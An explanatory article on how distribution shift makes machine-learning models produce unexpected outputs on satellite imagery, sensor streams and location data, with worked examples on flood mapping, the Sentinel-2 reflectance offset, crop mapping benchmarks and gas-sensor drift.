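# Unforeseen outputs of AI systems when real-world inputs change: satellite imagery, sensor streams and location data

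## What a trained model assumes about its inputs

Machine-learning models now turn satellite images into maps of floods and crops, sensor readings into warnings, and location records into traffic forecasts. Developers build such a model from examples rather than hand-written rules. Each example pairs an input with its correct answer, and an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers until its outputs match most of those answers. After that, the numbers usually stay fixed. The handbook entry *Distributional shift*, by Hernandez-Orallo, Martinez-Plumed and colleagues, describes the result as a static model of the world, built from historical data. When rivers change course, sensors age or people take new routes to work, the inputs change too, and the model's outputs can go wrong in ways its developers never measured.

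Flood mapping will serve as a running example. The European Union's Copernicus programme runs an automated service that detects floods in radar images from its Sentinel-1 satellites. Calm water reflects radar pulses away from the satellite and appears dark, while most land scatters part of each pulse back and appears brighter. A flood-mapping model marks the areas under water in these images.

### What a test score covers

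Each example pairs an input x (a radar image) with its correct answer y (flooded or dry). The joint distribution P(x, y) gives the probability of each input and answer occurring together. Training assumes that the examples are independent draws from this distribution. To test how well training worked, the developer scores the model on examples held back from training.

*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) gives the conditions under which a model's test score is a fair estimate of its error on new cases. The test data must not have been used to build the model, must be independent draws from a single distribution, and must be numerous enough. The new cases must also come from that distribution, because the score alone doesn't support an estimate for cases from any other.

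Developers break these conditions without meaning to. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) warns against comparing many models on one test set, since one of them may score best by luck. Keeping the distribution fixed is even harder. Freiesleben and Zezulka describe how researchers rebuilt ImageNet, a well-known collection of labelled photographs, following the original procedure as closely as they could. Existing models did about 11 to 14% worse on the new photographs. The researchers attributed the drop to subtle differences in how the two collections were assembled. Overuse of the old test set should have produced a larger gap for newer models, but newer and more accurate models showed a smaller one.

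Flood maps vary much more than that. *Conformal Risk Control for Sentinel-1 Flood Maps under Event Shift* (Nisfer, Iqbal and colleagues, 2026) tested a model on ten flood events, each time training it on all the other events in the dataset. The score is the area that both the model and a human expert mark as water, divided by the area that either marks, so 1 is a perfect match. The model scored 0.86 on the Mekong and 0.22 on Somalia. The average over the ten events was 0.53, which would have badly misled a user in Somalia about the map's accuracy there.

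### Which part of the distribution changes

Distribution shift is any difference between the data a model learned from and the data it meets in use. To sort the cases, it helps that probability theory allows two ways of splitting the joint distribution:

P(x, y) = P(x) · P(y | x) = P(y) · P(x | y)

Here P(x) is how often each input occurs, and P(y | x) is the probability of each answer given that input. P(y) is how common each answer is, and P(x | y) is how often each input occurs among cases with a given answer. The standard name for a shift depends on which of these factors changes.

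In *covariate shift*, P(x) changes and P(y | x) stays the same. An example is a flood model that was trained on radar images of open farmland and is now used over towns. Flooded streets can appear bright instead of dark in these images. *GFM Product Output Layers*, EODC's technical description of the Copernicus flood service, explains that standing water and upright walls together reflect the radar pulse straight back to the satellite. The physics has not changed, and a flooded street would have had the same correct label during training. But the training set had hardly any streets in it, so nothing corrected a rule like "bright means dry".

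In *label shift*, P(y) changes but P(x | y) stays the same. For example, flooded scenes become rare after the flood season ends, but they still look the same.

*Concept shift* is a change in P(y | x), so the same input now has a different correct answer. A flood is water in a normally dry place, so the Copernicus service subtracts a map of normal water, which it computed once from images taken from 2017 to 2021. If a new dam fills a valley in 2023, the water there is a reservoir, but a model that relies on the old map will keep reporting a flood. Concept shift may leave no trace in the inputs. *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) gives the extreme case, in which every answer in a yes-or-no task is reversed. The inputs stay exactly the same, but the old and new tasks directly contradict each other.

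*Semantic shift* happens when a correct answer that had probability zero in training starts to occur. For example, a model that can only output water or dry land receives an image of a valley buried by a mudflow. The model still outputs one of the two, although neither is right.

Papers use these names inconsistently. Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues (2025), in *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data*, treat concept shift and semantic shift as the same thing, whereas *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) reserves "semantic shift" for classes that never appeared in training. The narrower usage is more practical because it separates cases that need different fixes, such as an updated map for the reservoir and a model with a third possible answer for the mudflow.

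Whether a change is a covariate shift or a concept shift also depends on what counts as the input. Dry sand can return as little radar signal as water does, so a dark pixel is usually water over farmland but sand over a desert. If a model trained on farmland classifies one pixel at a time, moving it to the desert is a concept shift, because the same input now usually has a different correct label. If the input also includes the surrounding landscape, the move is a covariate shift, because the training set had no desert scenes.

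*General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (Chen and Xia, 2026) proves a deeper problem with concept shift. If an input could never have occurred in training, P(y | x) has no definite value there under the training distribution, so the question of whether it has changed has no answer. The paper's solution pairs the new inputs with training inputs so that the total distance between partners is small, with a small correction term that makes the pairing unique, and then averages how much the answers differ across the pairs. When the two sets of inputs have the same distribution and the correction is set to zero, this gives the ordinary definition. The amount of concept shift can depend on how distance between inputs is measured.

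### A worked example of label shift

A flood detector catches 90% of flooded scenes and wrongly flags 10% of dry ones. In a set of 1,000 scenes, half of them flooded, it catches 450 of the 500 floods and raises 50 false alarms, so 90% of its 500 alarms are right.

If the same model is given 1,000 scenes of which 5% are flooded, it still catches 90% of the floods (45 of 50) and still flags 10% of the dry scenes (95 of 950). Only 45 of its 140 alarms, or 32%, are now correct, although the model has not changed. Its overall accuracy is also the same, because it gets 900 of 1,000 scenes right in both cases.

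In general, if a share p of the scenes is flooded, the share of alarms that are right is

0.9p / (0.9p + 0.1(1 − p))

To get back to 90% at the lower flood rate without missing more floods, the developer would have to cut false alarms from 10% of dry scenes to about 0.5%.

Base rates differ enough between real floods to change how often a detector's alarms are correct. In the images that Nisfer and colleagues used, experts had labelled 24% of the usable pixels as water for the Mekong event and under 5% for the one in the United States (permanent water included). If a detector with the rates above worked pixel by pixel, about 74% of its alarms would be correct on the Mekong and about 30% in the United States. The difference in base rates alone would produce that gap, although the real events are not a pure case of label shift, since American floodwater and its surroundings may not look like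 those of the Mekong.

### How fast and how far the inputs move

Gradual shifts are usually called drift. *Shift Happens* (Bhope, Venkateswaran and colleagues, 2025) contrasts the slow wear of a sensor with the abrupt change that follows when someone recalibrates it between batches of data. Drift is harder to notice because each day's data look much like the previous day's. The Copernicus flood service has had to adjust for it. EODC reports that a newer version of the service recomputed its mask of dry surfaces that resemble water, using data from 2020 to 2022, partly because deserts were spreading. For changes that recur every year, the service keeps twelve maps of where water is normally found, one for each month.

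Shifts differ in distance as well as speed. *Distribution Shifts at Scale* (Ekim, Tadesse and colleagues, 2024) calls a shift near when the images come from the same satellite but the season, region or weather is new, and far when they come from a different satellite or type of sensor. *From Local Geometry to Global Pseudo Labeling for Robust Positive Unlabeled Learning* (2026) notes that this distinction mostly reflects how hard a shift is to handle and isn't based on a strict measure. The same is true of the distinction between in-distribution data, which resembles the training data, and out-of-distribution data, which doesn't.

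A model's accuracy can drop when its images come from a new source. Almansour and Tonguz (2026), in *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models*, trained three classifiers on one collection of aerial photographs and tested them on two others, using only the classes that the collections shared. Accuracy was 97 to 99% on held-out photographs from the first collection and 84 to 93% on the others. Doerksen and Kerner, in *EarthShift*, tested eight geospatial foundation models, which are large models pretrained on satellite or aerial data and then adapted to many mapping tasks. Across eleven tasks, these models performed around 20% worse on data from other periods, places, scales or sensors. Both results combine several causes, so they don't show how much a new season or a new camera alone would lower performance.

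### Nearby places and different places

Geographic data have two properties that weaken the assumption that samples are drawn independently from one distribution. The first is spatial autocorrelation, the tendency of nearby places to resemble each other. Two neighbouring fields share the same soil and weather, and often the same floods, so an image of the second field adds much less information than an independent sample would. Nisfer and colleagues cut each of their images into four tiles but, partly for this reason, did not count the tiles as four independent samples. Spatial autocorrelation can also distort cross-validation, in which a developer repeatedly holds back part of the data for testing.

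Spatial non-stationarity means that the relation between input and correct answer differs from place to place. The Copernicus service masks out dense vegetation, where its radar cannot sense water on the ground, and identifies it by the strength and variability of the radar return. According to EODC, no single set of cut-off values worked worldwide, so the developers tuned the values separately for each continent and let them vary with latitude and vegetation type. A model that applies one rule everywhere will therefore undergo something like concept shift when it is moved to a new place, even if no time has passed.

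### What makes an output unforeseen

An unforeseen output is one that the developer's tests gave no reason to expect. The definition depends on the developer's evidence, not on how much harm the output causes.

The definition excludes errors that the measured error rate already includes, such as the 95 false alarms of the detector above. These may well surprise a user who had heard that the alarms were 90% right, but the developer's tests put the false-alarm rate at 10% of dry scenes, and anyone who knew that floods had become rare could have worked out that a larger share of alarms would be false. Suppose instead that wet snow, which resembles water in radar images, raises the false-alarm rate from 10% to 60%. Nobody can tell whether a particular false alarm belongs to the original 10% or the additional 50%. The excess as a whole is still unforeseen, so the definition often has to apply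 to a group of outputs, even though it cannot classify each one.

Errors caused by documented limitations are not unforeseen either. EODC publishes a mask of areas where radar flood mapping does not work, including cities, dense forest and smooth tarmac, so a false flood on an airport runway is a known type of error. It adds advisory flags for images taken in wind, frost or drought. *Mapping Global Floods with 10 Years of Satellite Radar Data* (2024) also flags steep, built-up and arid areas.

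Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, start from the operating domain, the conditions for which the developer vouches for the system. A Chinese road sign lies outside the domain of a car built for Europe, and the developer can say so beforehand. A rare European sign lies inside the domain, but too few training images show it. Another European sign may appear in plenty of images without the model having learned to recognise it. Unforeseen outputs are most troubling when they come from gaps like the last two, because the developer has told users that the system works in those conditions.

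Outputs that an attacker forces are a different problem from those caused by natural changes in the inputs, though the model may fail in the same way. The survey *Robust Computer Vision in an Ever-Changing World* (Adhikarla, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) separates natural corruption of the data from adversarial corruption. Because an attacker looks for the model's weak points, the frequency of failures from natural causes such as snow is a poor guide to how often an attack would succeed. Odd outputs can also arise by chance. A generative model, which produces text or images, usually picks its output partly at random, so the same request can bring a different result each time. The developer can repeat the request many times to measure the spread of results. An odd result within that spread can be explained without any change in the inputs.

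A failure can be unforeseen even if a simple test would have revealed it. Suppose a developer tests a flood model only on summer images and releases it in Finland, where in March it maps melting snow as floodwater. Testing it on a dozen archived images from any past spring would have revealed the problem in an afternoon, and EODC's public documentation lists wet snow among the surfaces that look like water. The output is still unforeseen by the definition, because the tests the developer ran gave no hint of it. The less a developer tests, the more failures count as unforeseen, but the term doesn't excuse them. It describes only what the tests had shown by the day of release, so an unforeseen failure may have been easily foreseeable, which is roughly what negligence means. If the definition treated everything a developer should have expected as foreseen, applying it would mean disputing how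 much testing is reasonable instead of checking the test records. Once the developer has seen the March maps and published a warning about snow, the same output next spring is no longer unforeseen but a documented limitation.

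## How satellite images change under a model

The snow in the Finnish example changed what was on the ground, but a satellite image can also change while the ground stays the same. Optical satellites such as Europe's Sentinel-2 record sunlight that has passed down through the air, reflected off the surface and passed back up. The sensor splits this light into bands, which are ranges of wavelength, and the supplier's software turns the readings into the numbers a model receives. Any of these steps can alter the numbers.

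### From the ground to the stored pixel

Seasons cause the largest regular changes on the ground. A wheat field is green in spring, yellow at harvest and brown after ploughing. Crop-mapping models rely on the timing of these changes. *Transferability and operational reliability of a Prithvi crop classification foundation model* (2026) explains that Prithvi, a geospatial foundation model from NASA and IBM, suits this task because it takes images from several dates. After a cold spring, though, wheat may turn green three weeks late, and its sequence of images can then look like another crop's.

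The sun and the atmosphere also alter the light. A low winter sun dims the scene and lengthens the shadows, haze flattens the contrast, and cloud hides the ground. Suppliers correct for part of this. For Sentinel-2's Level-2A images, software estimates surface reflectance, the share of incoming sunlight that the ground reflects. It also labels each pixel as cloud, shadow, water and so on, sometimes wrongly. In *Introduction of additional Radiometric Offset in PB04.00 products*, on a European Space Agency (ESA) user forum, the Sentinel-2 technical manager Jan noted that the software sometimes labels built-up areas as cloud shadow. A pipeline that discards shadow pixels would then lose parts of towns.

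Sensors also differ in wavelength and resolution. Two satellites may each have a "red" band that covers slightly different wavelengths, so they record different values for the same leaf. NASA and IBM pretrained Prithvi on images with 30-metre pixels. One such pixel covers the area of nine 10-metre pixels from Sentinel-2 and may blend a field with the road beside it.

### The Sentinel-2 change of January 2022

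The supplier's software can change every new image overnight. Sentinel-2 files store reflectance as whole numbers, and until January 2022 the stored number was simply 10,000 times the reflectance. (A reply to Partha, in *Sentinel-2 processing baseline 4 changes*, on the forum of the data supplier Sentinel Hub, gives this rule.) Over very dark surfaces, noise can push a reading below zero. The old software cut such readings off at the bottom of the range, which lost information. The version that ESA introduced on 25 January 2022 made room for them by adding 1,000 to every stored value. According to ESA's *Level 2A Algorithms and Products*, users now have to take this off again before dividing:

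reflectance = (stored value − 1,000) / 10,000

Take a crop field that reflects 5% of red light and 40% of near-infrared light. The old files stored 500 and 4,000 for it, and the new ones store 1,500 and 5,000. A pipeline that still just divides by 10,000 gets reflectances of 0.15 and 0.50. Many models and maps use these two bands to calculate a vegetation index, because healthy leaves absorb red light and reflect near-infrared. With N for near-infrared and R for red, the index is

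(N − R) / (N + R)

For this field the correct value is 0.35 / 0.45 = 0.78, but the outdated pipeline computes 0.35 / 0.65 = 0.54. The extra 0.1 in each band cancels out in the difference but adds 0.2 to the sum, so the error is largest over dark surfaces, where the sum is small. The table shows this effect for three surfaces with made-up but realistic reflectances.

| Surface | Red | Near-infrared | Correct index | Index from the outdated pipeline |
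|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crop field | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.78 | 0.54 |
| Dark forest | 0.02 | 0.25 | 0.85 | 0.49 |
| Bare soil | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.14 |

The forest should have a higher index than the field, but the outdated pipeline gives it a lower one, so lowering a threshold to compensate would not restore the old map. For a model that receives only the stored numbers, this is a concept shift because 1,500 and 5,000 used to indicate thin vegetation and now indicate a thriving crop.

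Copernicus Australasia's *Sentinel-2 product upgrade* warned users in advance that the change posed a high risk to processing streams and to products made from the images, but some users still found out late. In *Sentinel-2 MSI Level-1c Band 10 values*, Alessandro learned about the offset while asking about odd values in a single band, and explained that it was less visible in the others. Another user was trying to make an image from January 2023 fit a vegetation threshold for bare ground that they had set through fieldwork. Ticking the setting for the offset in ESA's software didn't change the exported values, so the user subtracted 1,000 by hand. The official product specification printed the formula without its brackets. Read literally, it divides only the offset by 10,000, which turns 1,500 into 1,499.9.

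Whether a pipeline broke depended on where it got its images. Sentinel Hub corrected the values for customers who asked for reflectance, and told them in *Sentinel-2 processing baseline changes and dnFormat* that they would hardly notice. But *Sentinel-2 processing baseline changes and harmonizeValues* states that Sentinel Hub's copies of ESA's raw files changed along with the originals, and that some images published after the switch might still come from the old software. A pipeline therefore has to check each file's software version, not just its date.

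A program can also apply the correction twice. In *Offset applying on Element84 products*, a user asks whether a program is subtracting the offset from images that the supplier has already corrected. For the crop field above, a second subtraction would give reflectances of −0.05 and 0.30 and an index of 1.4. Real reflectances can't produce an index above 1, so a range check would catch the mistake. The same check would miss the 0.54 from the outdated pipeline, because that is an ordinary value for thin vegetation.

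### Haze, cloud and blur, one at a time

In *REOBench*, Li, Tao and colleagues (2025) applied twelve kinds of artificial corruption to high-resolution optical images, one at a time and each at five strengths. Some imitate changes in sunlight and atmosphere (brightness, haze, cloud), others imitate a faulty sensor or transmission (blur, noise, missing strips, compression), and the rest rotate, rescale or shift the image. They measured robustness by how far the average score on corrupted images fell below the score on clean ones, over six tasks. The average loss ranged from under 1 point to over 20.

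The three models have very different weaknesses, which can't be seen from their averages. This table gives each model's accuracy, in per cent, at naming the type of scene in an aerial photograph.

| Model | Clean | Brightness | Cloud | Haze | Motion blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SatMAE | 72 | 45 | 60 | 28 | 64 |
| Scale-MAE | 76 | 52 | 73 | 55 | 17 |
| GeoRSCLIP (large) | 97 | 96 | 96 | 96 | 71 |

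SatMAE and Scale-MAE both learned by filling in hidden parts of images, but SatMAE fails badly under haze and Scale-MAE under motion blur. A developer who tested Scale-MAE only under cloud would have expected almost no trouble. GeoRSCLIP learned by matching images with captions, and models of that kind lost much less performance on this task. Li and colleagues suggest that captions teach a model what a scene contains, while filling in pixels makes it rely on fine detail that haze or blur destroys. That is plausible, but the models were also pretrained on different data, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of captions.

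The advantage mostly disappears in tasks that need detail. When the models labelled every pixel of a city image, corruption lowered Scale-MAE's score from 69 to 60 on average and the large GeoRSCLIP's from 57 to 49. Scale-MAE lost slightly more but still scored much higher on corrupted images. Model size had no consistent effect. The larger GeoRSCLIP lost less than the smaller one when naming scenes, but more when labelling pixels.

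REOBench leaves out radar and Sentinel-2's multispectral images, and it measures only accuracy. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) examines whether the confidence of geospatial foundation models falls along with their accuracy.

### New places, dates and sensors

Doerksen and Kerner built EarthShift to test changes that artificial haze can't reproduce, such as moving a model to another continent. It consists of pairs of real datasets, in which one resembles the data the model learned from and the other differs in source, period, place, scale or sensor. Performance fell by around 20% on the second dataset, regardless of the model's architecture, size, pretraining or method of fine-tuning (further training that adapts a model to a task). The first version of the abstract put the average loss at 15–20%. General-purpose vision models and models trained from the start on labelled examples of the task were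 about as robust as the others.

EarthShift ranks models by a score called effective robustness, written ρ. The plain drop in performance is a poor measure because a weak model has fewer points to lose. In research on photo classifiers, effective robustness usually means a model's score on shifted data minus the typical score of models that do equally well on familiar data. Suppose that models scoring 90 on familiar data typically score 70 after a shift, and that models scoring 60 typically score 50. A model that falls from 90 to 74 then has an effective robustness of +4, while one that falls from 60 to 48 has −2, even though it loses fewer points (12 against 16). Doerksen and Kerner report their score as a percentage for each of five kinds of shift, then average the five. No model was best on every kind of shift. With full fine-tuning, each of the top three came first on one or two.

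In *MMEarth-Bench*, Gordon, Belongie and colleagues (2026) examined the effect of place alone, in more detail. They fine-tuned eight pretrained models on five tasks: estimating plant biomass, soil nitrogen, soil organic carbon and soil acidity, and predicting which of 100 mammal species live in an area. They left Africa out of the labelled training data and tested each model on Africa and on randomly chosen places elsewhere. The models did clearly worse in Africa on every task except biomass. The most accurate species model, Copernicus-FM, scored 0.99 out of 1 elsewhere and about 0.44 in Africa. Part of that gap may arise because many test places outside Africa lie close to training places and share their mammals, which makes the test there easier.

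Soil carbon shows how bad the outputs can get. The score for this task is

R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared deviations from the test average)

so a perfect model scores 1, and a model that always gives the average of the test data scores 0. Soils in the training data held 81 grams of organic carbon per kilogram on average, and those in the African test data 25, with a standard deviation of 43. A "model" that ignored the image and always answered 81 would score −(81 − 25)² / 43², or about −1.7, in Africa. Three of the eight pretrained models did worse than that in every run, with scores between −1.9 and −2.7. Even the best one stayed below 0.1. A user with no African soil samples would have had no way to find this out from the scores elsewhere, which were positive for every model.

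### Crops that vanish from the map

A model that sorts pixels into classes can go wrong in a new place and still produce a map that looks reasonable. Shang, Das and Eldawy (2026), in *Benchmarking Geospatial Foundation Models for Agriculture Applications*, tested Prithvi, SpectralGPT and SatMAE on crop mapping in Iowa, Minnesota, North Carolina and California. In each state they marked out three separate areas of 800 to 1,300 square kilometres, one for training, one for choosing the best version of the model, and one for testing. They therefore tested the models in a new area of the same state, which is a milder change than moving to another state. The input was Sentinel-2 images from early, middle and late in the 2024 season, and the labels came from the US Department of Agriculture's crop map.

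The scores for each class use the overlap measure from the flood example. In Iowa, Prithvi scored 34% for corn, 38% for soybeans and 0% for every other crop. SpectralGPT scored 62% for soybeans in Minnesota and 67% for cotton in North Carolina. Every model scored 0% for winter wheat in every state tested. SpectralGPT's average over crops ranged from 26% in North Carolina to 7% in California, where farms grow many irrigated and perennial crops.

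These scores are low, but they don't show how much the move to a new area lowered them. Shang and colleagues report no score for the area where each model trained, so we can't rule out that the wheat was too rare to learn in the first place. They also ran each model only once. SatMAE's crop average fell from 46 in Iowa to 3 in Minnesota, a gap so large that the researchers are still checking whether an error in numbering the classes caused it. Prithvi may also have been at a disadvantage because it was pretrained on 30-metre pixels but received 10-metre ones.

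The study's second task was to find pixels whose crop had changed since 2023. All three models did best in Minnesota and worst in California; SpectralGPT's F1 score was 86 in Minnesota and 19 in California. Shang and colleagues conclude that the region itself makes the task hard. Base rates may explain part of the gap. Many Minnesota farmers alternate corn and soybeans, so much of the land changes class every year, while a Californian orchard stays in place for decades. F1 combines the share of alarms that are right with the share of real changes found, and it falls when changes are rare. For example, the flood detector from the worked example of label shift would get an F1 of 90 with half the scenes flooded and 47 with 5% flooded.

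A classifier tends to default to common crops because it is right most often when it picks the class with the largest P(y) · P(x | y), which is how common the class is times how well the image fits it. If an image fits wheat three times as well as corn, but corn was twenty times as common in training, the model predicts corn, and in the training area that is usually correct. In a new area, images often fit every class less clearly, so the training frequencies determine more of the predictions. If wheat is common there, most of those predictions are wrong.

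Overall accuracy can hide a model's failure to identify rare crops. Suppose a test area has 10,000 pixels, of which 5,500 are corn, 4,000 soybeans, 300 alfalfa and 200 wheat. A model that gets 95% of the corn and soybeans right but never outputs alfalfa or wheat is correct on 9,025 pixels, or about 90%. Anyone using its map to estimate the wheat harvest would get zero. Averaging the accuracies for the four crops gives 47.5%, which at least shows that something is wrong.

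Even an average over classes can mislead if it includes easy ones. In North Carolina, SpectralGPT scored 44 over all classes but 26 over crops, because forest and open water, which it mapped very well, raised the overall average. Shang and colleagues therefore recommend reporting crops separately, which requires labels. In a region without labels, the user may have to rely on a separate check for unfamiliar images, such as the one Ekim and colleagues developed.

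### Whether broader pretraining would cure it

Labelled satellite images are scarce, but unlabelled images of the whole planet are plentiful. Geospatial foundation models learn from the unlabelled images, in the hope that fewer places will be new to them and they will need few local labelled examples. Some evidence supports this. *Analysing Satellite Imagery Classification under Spatial Domain Shift across Geographic Regions* compared training methods designed for transfer to new regions and found them all weak. Ordinary training did better than these methods when it started from CLIP, a model pretrained on web images and their captions. In MMEarth-Bench, a model that Gordon and colleagues trained from scratch on all the available kinds of data ranked first outside Africa but fourth in Africa. They think the pretrained models benefited from pretraining on unlabelled African images.

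Pretraining has not yet made models lose less accuracy when conditions change. In EarthShift, pretrained models were about as robust as models without pretraining. *PANGAEA* (2024) had already reported that geospatial foundation models did not consistently beat models trained only on the task's labelled data. There is also reason to expect a limit to what pretraining can do, because unlabelled images can teach a model what African soil looks like from above but not how much carbon it holds. Where the relation between image and label differs from place to place, the model needs local labels. Crop mapping fits this pattern. *Transferability and operational reliability of a Prithvi crop classification foundation model* cites studies in which fine-tuning on labels from the target region restored accuracy, and notes that crop models lost accuracy in new regions long before foundation models existed.

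It is difficult to judge from published scores whether later pretrained models will do better than these early ones. In *No One Knows the State of the Art in Geospatial Foundation Models*, Corley, Lehmann and colleagues (2026) audited 152 papers from 2019 to 2025 and found 252 cases in which at least two papers gave a score for the same model on the same test, apparently under the same procedure. The scores differed by 5 points or more in 47 of these cases, and by 10 or more in 18. For the model CROMA on a test of mapping cashew plantations, one paper gives 30.1 and another 62.2.

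Most of the repeated scores agreed closely, with a median difference of 0.1 points. Some of this agreement may be due to copying, since papers often take scores from one another. Large gaps don't prove that anyone made a mistake. For example, the two CROMA papers may have used different output layers with the model, but neither describes its set-up fully enough to tell.

To show that broader pretraining data helps, researchers have to change the data and keep the model the same, but most papers change both. Of the 126 papers in the audit that name their pretraining data, 94 used a combination that no other paper used. Corley and colleagues cite earlier work in which the apparent advantage of geospatial models over ordinary ones shrank or disappeared when they were compared using the same image sizes and similar data.

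Corley and colleagues argue that the variety of satellite data, which some researchers cite as a reason against one standard test, can't explain the CROMA gap, because the gap arose on a single dataset. They answer the objection that the field is young and will fix the problem on its own by pointing out that the number of tests used by only one paper rose from 13 in 2022 to 98 in 2025. They accept that developers would be tempted to tune their models to a fixed set of shared tests, and want to add new places and dates over time. *GEO-Bench-2* (Simumba, Lehmann and colleagues, 2025) proposes a common procedure across 19 datasets.

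These disagreements between papers matter less for EarthShift and MMEarth-Bench. Each tested all its models under one procedure, so their finding that current models lose accuracy in new conditions doesn't depend on scores copied from other papers. But a claim that a new model has halved that loss would be hard to accept if the old and new figures came from different papers.

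## How sensor streams and location data change under a model

Satellite images come from a supplier who corrects them and usually announces software changes, but many other sensors have no one who does this. A river gauge or a microphone on a pump sends time-stamped readings straight to a model, and those readings can drift for years while the river or the pump stays the same. Location data, which record where phones, vehicles and ships are, can go wrong in similar ways. They also change when people change their habits, sometimes within days.

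### What a faulty river gauge sends

Take a gauge that reports the depth of a river every ten minutes to a model that forecasts floods. Many of its slow faults fit one equation:

reading = gain × true depth + offset

A working gauge has a gain of 1 and an offset of 0. If the gauge slips 20 centimetres down its post, the offset changes and every reading is 20 centimetres too high. If ageing lowers the gain to 0.9, the error grows with depth, from 10 centimetres at 1 metre to 40 centimetres at 4 metres. A technician who checks the gauge in a dry summer will find only the small error. *AutoML for Multi-Class Anomaly Compensation of Sensor Drift* (Schaller, Kruse and colleagues, 2025) lists contamination, ageing, mechanical wear and changes in the surroundings as causes of drift. It gives lower sensitivity, meaning smaller readings under the same conditions, as a typical effect of ageing.

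How much a sensor error matters depends on what the model computes. If the model uses only the rise in depth over the past hour, a constant offset cancels out in the subtraction, but a gain of 0.9 makes every rise look 10% smaller than it is.

The table gives some common faults and their likely effect on the forecast. A model with other inputs, such as rainfall, may do better.

| Fault | What the model receives | What it tends to output |
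|---|---|---|
| Offset (the gauge slips down) | Depths that are all too high by the same amount | Warnings without a flood |
| Loss of gain with age | Depths that are too low, especially in a flood | Late or missing warnings |
| Mud over the sensor | A delayed and smoothed version of the depth | Late warnings and peaks that are too low |
| Saturation (water above the gauge's 5-metre limit) | A steady 5.0 metres | A forecast that the river has stopped rising |
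| Dropped readings | Gaps, repeated old values or a code number | A frozen forecast, or a wild one |
| Upstream clock one hour fast | Correct depths with the wrong times | A flood wave forecast an hour late for the town downstream |
| Replacement sensor with a different offset | A sudden step | A flood wave that doesn't exist |
| New firmware that averages over an hour | Lower and smoother peaks | Flash floods that look harmless |

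Saturation is especially risky because the sensor readings look steady just when the river is most dangerous. Replacement parts and new firmware, like the Sentinel-2 change of January 2022, introduce errors overnight. A maintenance log may give the date of such a change, but ageing is gradual and has no specific date.

Missing readings do the most damage when the stand-in value looks like data. Landers (2026), in *Jacobian-Velocity Bounds for Deployment Risk Under Covariate Drift*, used hourly readings from gas sensors in an Italian city. The dataset marks missing values as −200, and Landers removed those rows first. If a program left them in, one missing hour would change the daily average of a sensor that normally reads about 1,000 to (23 × 1,000 − 200) / 24 = 950, which looks like a slightly cleaner day. For a gas concentration that is normally around 2, the average would be (23 × 2 −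 200) / 24 = −6.4. As with the Sentinel-2 offset, a range check on these averages would catch only the negative one.

### Gas sensors over 36 months

Researchers have studied sensor ageing most closely in the "electronic nose", an array of gas sensors with a classifier. Each metal-oxide sensor conducts electricity differently when gas molecules settle on its heated surface. Most of these sensors respond to many gases, so the classifier has to identify a gas from the pattern across the array.

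In San Diego, a team exposed the same 16 sensors to six gases over 36 months and collected 13,910 measurements. *Chemical gas sensor array dataset* (Fonollosa, Rodríguez-Luján and Huerta, 2015) describes each measurement as 50 seconds of clean air, 100 seconds of one gas at a chosen concentration, then 200 seconds of clean air. Eight numbers summarise each sensor's response, so the classifier receives 128 numbers per measurement. The team controlled the gas mixture and airflow by computer, kept the heater voltage constant and presented the gases in random order. With these controls, if the response to the same gas at the same concentration changed over the months, the sensors themselves had probably changed.

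Vergara, Vembu and colleagues (2012), in *Chemical gas sensor drift compensation using classifier ensembles*, introduced these data and a method for coping with the drift, in which an ensemble of classifiers votes. According to *Metal Oxide Gas Sensor Drift Compensation Using a Two-Dimensional Classifier Ensemble*, the classifiers were support vector machines, a standard type, and the more accurate ones had more weight. Zhang and Zhang (2015), in *Domain Adaptation Extreme Learning Machines for Drift Compensation in E-nose Systems*, trained a model on the old measurements plus a few labelled ones from the later period, weighting errors on each group separately. Their method amounts to recalibration, since someone has to expose the ageing sensors to known gases again to get the new labels.

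Many later papers tested their classifiers in a way that hid the drift. Schaller and colleagues compared two tests on the same data. One was ten-fold cross-validation, which ignores the dates of the measurements. The other used the first five of the dataset's ten batches (months 1 to 16) for training and the last five (months 17 to 36) for testing. The table gives F1 scores, where 1 is perfect.

| Model | Cross-validation | Trained on months 1–16, tested on months 17–36 |
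|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.98 | 0.56 |
| Support vector machine | 0.98 | 0.43 |
| Logistic regression | 0.95 | 0.50 |
| Decision tree | 0.97 | 0.40 |
| Ensemble of Vergara and colleagues | 0.98 | 0.29 |
| AutoML-DC (Schaller and colleagues) | 0.99 | 0.76 |

In cross-validation, the training set includes measurements similar to a test measurement from month 36 and taken in the same month, so the classifier is never tested on sensors older than those it learned from. In a factory, an electronic nose's sensors are always older than they were when its training data was collected. The ensemble fell to 0.29 partly because the test stopped all training after month 16, and an ensemble can only adjust the weights of its members if it keeps getting labelled data.

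Ageing can't explain the whole drop either. In the counts that Fonollosa and colleagues published, toluene makes up 2% of the measurements in the first five batches (79 of 3,633) and 17% in the last five (1,754 of 10,277). A classifier trained on so few toluene measurements would have done badly on the gas even with new sensors. Landers left toluene out and still found a large drop in accuracy. A neural network trained on the first two batches, with its settings chosen on the next three, averaged 58% accuracy on the other five gases in the last five batches, compared with 20% for guessing.

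### Why the same drift harms one model more than another

Landers also explains why two models that look equally good can respond very differently to the same ageing sensors. For a small change in the readings,

change in output ≈ slope 1 × change in reading 1 + slope 2 × change in reading 2 + …

where each slope is how strongly the output depends on that reading. Suppose reading 1 drifts by 0.3 and reading 2 doesn't drift at all. If a model has slopes of 2 and 0.1, its output moves by 0.6. If the slopes are 0.1 and 2, the output moves by only 0.03. Both models may have scored the same on fresh data, where neither reading had drifted, so the test before release gave no reason to prefer the second.

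The remedy is to make the model less sensitive to changes in the directions in which the sensor readings are drifting. Landers estimated four such directions from the first five batches and penalised sensitivity along them during training. Accuracy in the last five batches rose from 58% to 68%. Four random directions gave 57%, so the improvement depended on choosing the directions of drift. Reducing sensitivity equally in every direction lowered accuracy to 50%, although accuracy varied much less from batch to batch.

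An average can still hide a bad failure. One version of Landers's method averaged 66% correct over the five gases but recognised acetaldehyde only 7% of the time. Another recognised acetaldehyde 37% of the time but averaged 60%. The second version is clearly better for someone who installed the system to detect acetaldehyde.

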